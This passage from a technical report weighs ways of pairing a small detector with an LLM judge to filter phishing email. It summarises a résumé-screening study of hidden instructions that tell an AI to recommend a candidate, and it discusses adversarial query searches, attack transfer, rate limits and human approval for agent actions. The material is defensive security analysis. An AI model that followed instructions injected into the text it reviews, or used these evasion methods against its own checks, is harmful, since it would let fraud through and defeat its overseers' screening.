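| No attack, independent errors | 200 | 300 | 60 | 440 |
| No attack, shared errors | 200 | 300 | 150 | 350 |
| Attack fools only the detector, independent errors | 520 | 300 | 156 | 664 |
| Attack transfers to the judge, shared errors | 520 | 475 | 380 | 615 |

In the last row, either-flags delivers only 95 fewer phishing emails than the judge alone. In *JevAdvBench*, attacks found on Jev flipped a third to a half of other models' correct decisions, so transfer on this scale is plausible. Confirm-flags does a little better when the two systems miss more of the same emails, but it still delivers more phishing than either system alone.

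Confirm-flags also restores some of the attack surface that replacing the judge removed, because an email that the detector has correctly flagged goes to a judge that might follow an instruction in the email to release it. Under either-flags, that instruction can work only if the detector also passes the email.

The choice then depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose 1% of incoming mail is phishing, nobody attacks either system, and the two systems share 50 of their false alarms per 10,000 harmless emails. Out of 10,000 emails, either-flags delivers 15 phishing emails and holds about 248 harmless ones, while confirm-flags delivers 35 and holds about 50. Either-flags prevents 20 misses but adds about 198 false alarms, so it is worth using if one missed phishing email does more harm than about ten false alarms. If only 0.1% of the mail is phishing, a miss has to do more harm than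 about a hundred false alarms.

Combining systems helps most when they make different mistakes. Le and colleagues combined the scores of up to four LLM judges and gained little. The best single judge had an F1 of 0.880, the best pair 0.896 and the best trio 0.901, and every group of four did worse than the best trio within it. Sometimes a weaker judge helped more than a stronger one because it made different errors. This favours pairing a detector with a judge over pairing two judges, but Le and colleagues didn't test that. The company can measure the benefit by counting how many phishing emails both systems miss, with and without attacks.

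### A confirm-flags system for résumés

*RAPIDS* (Augey, Levy and Akdemir, 2026) describes a confirm-flags system from the job site Indeed. The system looks for hidden instructions in résumés, such as an order to recommend the candidate. The first stage is a small Qwen3-based detector called Sentinel-v2, and the second is an LLM judge, GPT-5-mini.

Without further training, Sentinel-v2 caught only 2% of the attacks in the synthetic test. The researchers took 737 injections from real résumés and about 40 they had written, had a language model expand them to 10,000, and put these into real résumés. Fine-tuning on these résumés took less than an hour, cost $1 to $2 and raised the share caught to 95%. They then lowered the threshold until the detector caught 99%, because the judge can't catch attacks that the detector misses.

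The complete system caught 98.1% of the synthetic attacks and 98.2% of 168 real ones. According to the published rates, the detector missed one real attack, the judge alone would have missed two, and the combination missed all three.

On 1,777 harmless résumés, the combination raised 3 false alarms, compared with 7 for the judge alone and about 63 for the detector alone. It also cut the average time per résumé from 2.4 seconds for the judge alone to 0.115 seconds, and the fee for a million résumés from $389 to $13.70. At the same prices, the combination would save our company less than $4 a day on its 10,000 daily emails, which is a poor reason to accept more missed phishing.

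These results come from attacks written in advance. The synthetic test used disguises that weren't in the detector's training data, but nobody searched for wording that gets past the finished system, so its resistance to an adaptive attacker is unknown. The real attacks came from a monitoring program that uses an LLM to flag suspicious résumés, so attacks that fool LLMs may be missing from the test, which would make the recall look too high.

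Augey and colleagues recommend sending the judge a random sample of the résumés that the detector passes. Our company should do this with any confirm-flags system. If a new kind of attack appears in 1 in 10,000 résumés and the detector always misses it, the judge would have to read about 10,000 passed résumés to come across one example, which would cost about $4.

### Limiting what the attacker learns and gains

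The company can also try to make searches harder by hiding the detector's probabilities. This has no downside, but it barely hindered the searches against Jev and GPT-6 Astra, so the company shouldn't count on it.

Query limits should do more against long searches. Howe and colleagues found that success grows steadily with the attacker's effort, so a limit lowers the attacker's chances but doesn't eliminate them. Half of FlipJev's successes took more than 1,380 queries, and a fraudster limited to 50 test emails would miss most of them. The company has to count similar messages across all senders, because a fraudster can get around a per-address limit by registering more addresses.

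Delaying the feedback has a limited effect because the fraudster can test candidates in batches. If each verdict arrived an hour late, 1,380 queries sent one after another would take 57 days. FlipJev tests 64 candidates per round, which would reduce this to about 22 hours. Limits of this kind don't affect someone who searches on a copy of the detector or on downloaded weights.

The remaining option is to reduce the damage that a delivered email can do. The expected loss is roughly

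number of phishing emails × miss rate × chance that a delivered email causes harm × cost of the harm

Halving the third factor helps as much as halving the miss rate, and it also works against attacks nobody has found yet. The company could require a phone call to a known number before anyone changes a supplier's bank details. It could use login keys that work only on the genuine site, so a fake login page can't collect usable credentials. If an AI agent reads the mail, the company can require a person's approval before the agent sends money or files.

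### Choosing an arrangement

The table's recommendations are based on the arithmetic above and on attacks against single systems, because none of the studies discussed here ran an adaptive attack against a detector and a judge together.

| Task | Attacker's access | Costlier error | Volume | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, with plenty of labelled mail | Sees only whether mail arrives | A miss | Thousands a day | Either-flags, with an adversarially trained detector |
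| Phishing, with plenty of labelled mail | Sees only whether mail arrives | About equal | Millions a day | Confirm-flags with a low first threshold, and a random sample of passed mail to the judge |
| A policy that changes often, with few labels | Sees only decisions | Either | Thousands a day | Keep the judge, improve its template, and screen for injections |
| Any task with a public detector | Can download the weights | A miss | Any | Fine-tune privately, test triggers from the public version, and use either-flags |
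| Text that an AI agent will act on | Can buy access to the same models | A miss | Any | Either-flags, plus approval for harmful actions |
| Rejecting applicants or closing accounts | Sees only decisions | A false alarm | Any | Confirm-flags, with a person making the final decision |
| Short texts in which only a few words can vary | Any | A miss | Low enough for many copies per text | A certified detector, with the judge for texts that get no certificate |
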